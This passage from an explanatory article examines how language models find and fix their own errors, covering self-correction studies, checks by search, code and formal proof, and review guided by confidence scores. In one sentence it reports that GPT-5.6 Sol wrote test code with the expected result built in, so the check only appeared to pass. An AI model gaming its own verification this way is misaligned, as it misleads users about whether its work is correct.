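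Chain length alone gave about 67 percent, so the graph and the text of the steps added about 10 points. The method also doesn't identify the faulty step. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and the method correctly classifies 77 percent of both right and wrong answers, it would flag 284 of every 1,000 chains, and only 77 of those would have a wrong answer.

### Correction without outside evidence

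Finding an error is useful only if the correction is right, and a model that reconsiders its answers may also change correct ones to wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in five models. Each model answered a question, then reviewed and revised its answer without tools or any hint about whether it was right.

The benefit was largest on SAT problems, in which the model must set several variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and models changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1 percent of all cases.

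The results were more mixed on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35 to 34.5 percent. DeepSeek V3.1 gained almost 12 points on the questions without multiple-choice options. Across the BBEH tasks, models gained more where answers were easier to verify.

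A very accurate model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose it reviews 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. If it corrects half of the false claims but spoils 1 percent of the true ones, it fixes 10 and spoils 9.8, so the number of false claims barely changes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did well when it reviewed its answers to the BBEH questions without options, raising its accuracy from 80.9 to 82.3 percent. It corrected about 9 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 0.5 percent of its right ones. At those rates, reviewing the 1,000 claims would raise the number of false ones from 20 to about 23. The rates would probably be different on easier material, but a small gain on hard questions does not show that reviewing helps a model that is already 98 percent accurate.

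The study also has no comparison with answering each question again from the beginning, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than from recognising a mistake.

### Checks that use outside evidence

Stav and colleagues distinguish this kind of self-correction from methods that use search results, program output or another model's feedback. Such evidence can reveal an error that the model would repeat on every attempt, but only in claims that the evidence can test.

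| Check | What it tests | How an error can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether a source supports a factual claim | The source is wrong, out of date or about a different case |
| Running code | Whether a calculation or program gives the expected result | The code tests the wrong thing or too few cases |
| Formal proof | Whether each step follows from stated assumptions | The formal statement differs from what the user meant |

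Search is the only one of these methods that can check a date or a name. It made gpt-5-thinking's biographies much more accurate, although the model used it while writing, not to check a finished text. But search can also confirm a claim that doesn't apply to the user, such as the English prescription charge for someone in Wales.

Running code works well for arithmetic, where computers rarely make mistakes. But it tests only the program the model wrote, which may have the expected result written into it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Testing examples can also miss a rare exception, as with the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

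A proof checker such as Lean would reject any attempted proof of that claim, because the claim is false. It can't confirm that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, but where it applies, it almost never accepts an invalid step. This makes retrying very effective. A model that is right 98 percent of the time and gets three independent attempts at each step fails all three only 8 times in a million. It therefore completes 100 steps 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent when voting on three attempts. If the model can't find a valid step, the chain stops, so the user knows it has failed.

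### Checking the least confident claims

Outside checks require money or a person's time, so it may be practical to check only some of the claims. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a reviewer reads the 100 with the lowest confidence and recognises every error among them. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the reviewer finds 2 errors on average, as in a random sample. If 60 percent of the errors are among those 100 claims, the reviewer finds 12, or about one for every eight claims read. Finding the other 8 would require reading the remaining 900 claims, or about 112 per error.

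Whether 60 percent is realistic depends on how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, which the AUROC measures. The table shows how many errors fall in the least confident tenth of claims at several AUROC values, assuming that the confidence scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors in the least confident 100 claims |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
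| 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 0.82 | 10 |
| 0.87 | 12 |

The small models tested on long answers had AUROCs of around 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.82 for agreement among repeated responses. A reviewer who relied on stated confidence would thus find about a quarter of the errors, and one who relied on agreement would find about half. Finding 60 percent of the errors would require a somewhat better signal.

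DeltaBench provides more direct evidence for reasoning chains. It tested process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. The best one gave its lowest score to a faulty section in 49 percent of chains. In 55 percent, the first faulty section was among the two lowest-scoring sections, which make up about 12 percent of an average chain. This is close to the 60 percent assumed for a tenth of the chain. But the model that scored each chain was not the one that wrote it, and nearly all the chains contained errors. A reviewer of more accurate chains would also have to decide which chains to read.

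A reviewer who reads only the doubtful claims will miss errors that the model makes consistently and with high confidence. The reviewer could also read a random sample of the confident claims to estimate how many such errors remain, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 8 of the other 900 claims are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include none of those errors about 40 percent of the time.
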